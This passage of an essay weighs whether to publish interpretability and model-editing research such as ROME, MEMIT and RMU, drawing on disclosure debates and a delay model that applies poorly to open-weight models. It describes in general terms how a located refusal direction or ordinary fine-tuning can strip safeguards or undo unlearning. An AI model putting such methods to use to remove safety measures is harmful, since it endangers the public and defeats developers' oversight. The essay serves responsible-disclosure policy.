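However, publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and can reach the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this is usually true of software flaws, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and install it over the internet. Misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

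The security problem with editing methods is partly social and partly technical. Malicious edits can exploit readers' trust in fluent answers, but developers can adopt technical defences such as signatures and methods for reversing edits. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the general benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a method that slightly harms security could still be worth publishing.

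Researchers can get some of the benefits of scrutiny without publishing everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full public release, public release with the dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The lead researcher could restrict material only if an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert agreed. The three would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a milder restriction would be enough, and when to reconsider. They would also sign a public notice of the restriction, and anyone could challenge it.

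This would make secrecy easier to question, but a few vetted testers are less likely to find a flaw than the whole field is. The paper's own pilot study of ten alignment papers suggests that outside testers are needed, since none of those on mechanistic interpretability tested worst cases. Ten papers is a very small sample, however.

### A different worry: faster progress

Much of the debate about withholding interpretability research concerns AI progress rather than misuse. Some researchers fear that a better understanding of neural networks will help companies build more capable models before anyone can control them. The two worries call for different precautions. Telling a developer privately about a weakness in its model's refusals reduces the risk of misuse, but doing the same with a way to make models more efficient gives the method to the people best able to use it.

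In April 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the worry that publishing interpretability research could help make AI models more capable, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text, had been a core motivation for two papers on improving models. They expected the risk to grow, because tools good enough to help with safety would probably also help with capabilities.

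Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers first show work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. A private document reaches the fewest people, then a post on a specialist forum, a preprint and a conference paper. As the audience grows, a smaller share of it cares mainly about safety. They thought that finding another circuit of a familiar kind carried very little risk, and that a basic insight into how networks learn could carry much more. They advised caution because nobody can unpublish a finding, and because a few findings probably account for most of the research's effect, which makes several harmless papers weak evidence that a major discovery will also be harmless.

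In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, supported a closed network of researchers from different organisations. They would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares did not think the field was close to dangerous insights yet, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected serious capability improvements to appear before interpretability had made AI safe, so he thought the field would have to become private before those improvements appeared. He thought it was much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

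Hobbhahn and Chan also collected statements from other researchers. Stephen Casper of MIT wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Secret work can still leak, and others can copy it. Casper wanted anyone who did such work to have no financial interest in the result.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed that the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it. He wanted a large, open field that values understanding models over improving their scores, and thought "do no harm" was too high a standard. He favoured asking whether a result would directly help someone who works on capabilities, but thought trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse researchers. He was especially concerned about this happening to newcomers, whose first projects are very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

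Advice to choose safer projects is useful only when researchers can foresee what they will find. Researchers building a tool to remove refusals have a good idea of the risk from the start, but those studying how a model represents harmful requests may discover only at the end that one direction controls its refusals. They then still have to decide whether to publish.

Commenters on the post also objected that secrecy would prevent much of the progress in interpretability if the field advances through software that thousands of people use, complain about and repair. Secrecy would do little harm to progress if the field advances through one great insight, which a small group could keep private. Editing methods have mostly developed in the first way. AlphaEdit and BetaEdit, which other teams built on ROME and MEMIT, each corrected a weakness in earlier methods.

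The worry that publishing will help make AI more capable seems weak for editing methods. Editing usually leaves a model's general abilities unchanged or makes them worse, and in most tests steering has been less effective than prompting. The worry is stronger for basic discoveries about how networks compute. Lucius, a contributor to the 2023 post, thought that reliable safety work might require enough understanding to write a model like GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who could do that could probably also design much better models.

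Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. Explaining a loan decision is different from making a model more capable, but it gives companies a reason to follow the research closely. Amodei also argued that the field is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community takes part, and urged academics and rival companies to do more.

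Casper and Nanda have continued to work openly. In 2025, both published a detailed research agenda for the field with Sharkey and colleagues, and Casper helped to write *Deep Ignorance*, which released its models. They evidently judged these projects worth publishing, but they might decide differently about a more dangerous finding.

The most recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes interpretability as inherently dual-use and includes ROME and MEMIT among its examples. It advises researchers to work with developers to fix a deployed model's weaknesses before publishing detailed analyses of them, and sometimes not to publish an analysis of a safety-critical behaviour at all. But it rejects restrictions on the field as a whole, because openness lets outsiders find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. It leaves researchers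 to decide when a finding is dangerous enough to withhold.

### What researchers and conferences do now

Most researchers publish their editing methods in full and discuss the risks in a short statement. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues warn about misinformation and then advise against treating language models as authoritative sources in critical settings. This advice is sensible for users, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the code.

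Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge have been more careful with their data. Li and colleagues published RMU but withheld their most sensitive test questions. This keeps the dangerous part of the project private and still lets others test the method.

Conferences ask authors about these risks but leave most of the decision to them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) includes the full checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The conference asks authors to discuss possible harms and suggests restricted release as one way to reduce them. It does not require authors to release code, but anyone who presents a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. Researchers could therefore withhold the code for an editing method but would be expected to explain the method.

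The checklist also has an item on safeguards, but it asks only about data and models with a high risk of misuse. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), which introduces a fact-editing method, answers that its safeguard is to release code and instructions but no edited model. This prevents people from downloading an altered model by mistake but does little against deliberate misuse, because anyone can run the code on a public model. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) answers that the item does not apply because the paper releases no models or datasets. Both answers fit the wording of the question, which does not cover the risk that a published method or finding could itself help an attacker.

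Even researchers who recognise a risk often do little about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for harm is more obvious than in model editing. The researchers acknowledged in 31 of these papers that others could misuse the work, but in only seven of those did they report a specific countermeasure, such as telling the affected company about a flaw or restricting access.

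Some authors publish their measurements but not their tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studied how people can manipulate which sources AI search engines cite. It reported the results because companies already sell this kind of manipulation and defenders need to know how serious it is, but it withheld the templates for generating the content. This works well when the finding and the tool are separate, as they are here. For ROME, the formula is most of the tool, so a paper that explained the method but left out the code would stop only people who could not write the code themselves.

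### Comparing the ways to release

Researchers can release everything, publish a paper without code, delay publication, tell developers privately, or publish nothing. The table gives a judgement of how well each option would work for four kinds of research:

| Option | Fact-editing method | Erasure method | Method for removing hazardous knowledge | Finding that shows where a safeguard sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
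| Full release | Usually best | Usually best | Usually best, without the hazardous text | Risky if the model's weights are public |
| Paper without code | Stops only unskilled users | Slows testing more than misuse | Slows testing more than misuse | Helps until someone builds a tool |
| Delayed release | Helps if a detector is nearly ready | Little benefit | Helps if outsiders can test it first | Helps if developers can protect their next model |
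| Private notice | No obvious person to notify | Helps if a product relies on a flawed method | Helps if a developer relies on a flawed method | Works well for models that only the developer runs |
| No publication | Attackers can still fine-tune | Users can't check what it removes | Developers may trust an untested safeguard | Reasonable only for a severe, hard-to-find weakness |

For fact editing, the first premise of the argument for withholding methods usually doesn't hold. A short delay could still make sense if the researchers are also building a way to detect the edits, because publishing the two together would give defenders a better start.

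The main misuse of an erasure method is censorship by a model's owner. Keeping the methods secret would do little to stop a company that has its own researchers or can filter its model's replies. But it would hurt users who want to know whether information has been removed from a model or is only being kept out of its replies, because the tests for this come from the same field.

Hiding the details of a method for removing hazardous knowledge would protect little. Publishing them could show attackers what to reverse, but people have undone RMU, one such method, with ordinary training that didn't require knowing which layers it had changed. A greater danger is that a developer trusts the method too much. The hazardous text used for training and testing does need protection, and researchers can share it with vetted teams.

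Findings about safeguards are the hardest case because the same knowledge can help a developer strengthen refusals and help someone else remove them. The harm from publishing depends on who has the weights. If only the developer can change the model, knowing which direction controls refusal is of limited use to outsiders, though they might still search for prompts that avoid activating it. If anyone can download the model, the finding can become a working attack almost immediately. Researchers could still publish the evidence that a safeguard is weak and leave out its exact location, just as the search-engine study left out its templates. This delays an attack only until someone else finds the location, which may not take long once people know that it exists.

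### When nobody can recall the model

The practice of private notice comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch, and then publishes. The delay gives the company time to repair most copies before attackers learn about the flaw.

Commey gives the condition for such a delay to succeed: defenders must put their protection in place before attackers find the flaw themselves and before the planned publication. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers succeed at rate *λ*, and publication comes after *τ* years. The chance that defenders finish first is then

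*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)]

If defenders need six months on average, *μ* is 2. With Commey's rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, defenders have a 52% chance of finishing first if the researcher waits six months and a 64% chance if the researcher waits a year. Waiting forever would raise this only to 68%, because attackers may discover the flaw on their own. If defenders have no way to repair the model, *μ* and their chance of finishing first are both zero, however long the researcher waits.

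A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. It can also watch for attempts to exploit the weakness, so *μ* may be quite high. Once a company releases the weights, it can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. People who want a model without refusals will keep the old one, so the repair won't stop them.

Researchers may also have no good fix to offer. Refusal depends on how the whole model learned to respond to harmful requests, so a fix is rarely as simple as changing a line of code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was for owners to replace the whole system in each building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly.

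Deciding whom to tell is also harder. A program usually has one maker, but a popular open-weight model may have thousands of modified copies from different publishers, and many companies may run it for customers. Telling only the original developer leaves most of these publishers and companies unprepared, while telling all of them makes a leak likely. Commey's calculation does not include leaks, so it probably overstates the value of private notice in these cases.

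Private notice is still worthwhile because the developer can protect its next model, and companies that run the current one can add filters around it. But a long delay has a drawback that it does not have for ordinary software. People keep using and building on the released model without knowing how weak its safeguards are, and other developers may release models with the same weakness. A few weeks or months may be enough to warn the main companies and prepare a defence for future models.

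If researchers find the weakness before the weights are released, the developer can still try to repair the model, retrain it without the hazardous text, or offer it only through its own servers. This is a good reason for developers to give outside interpretability researchers access before releasing an open-weight model.
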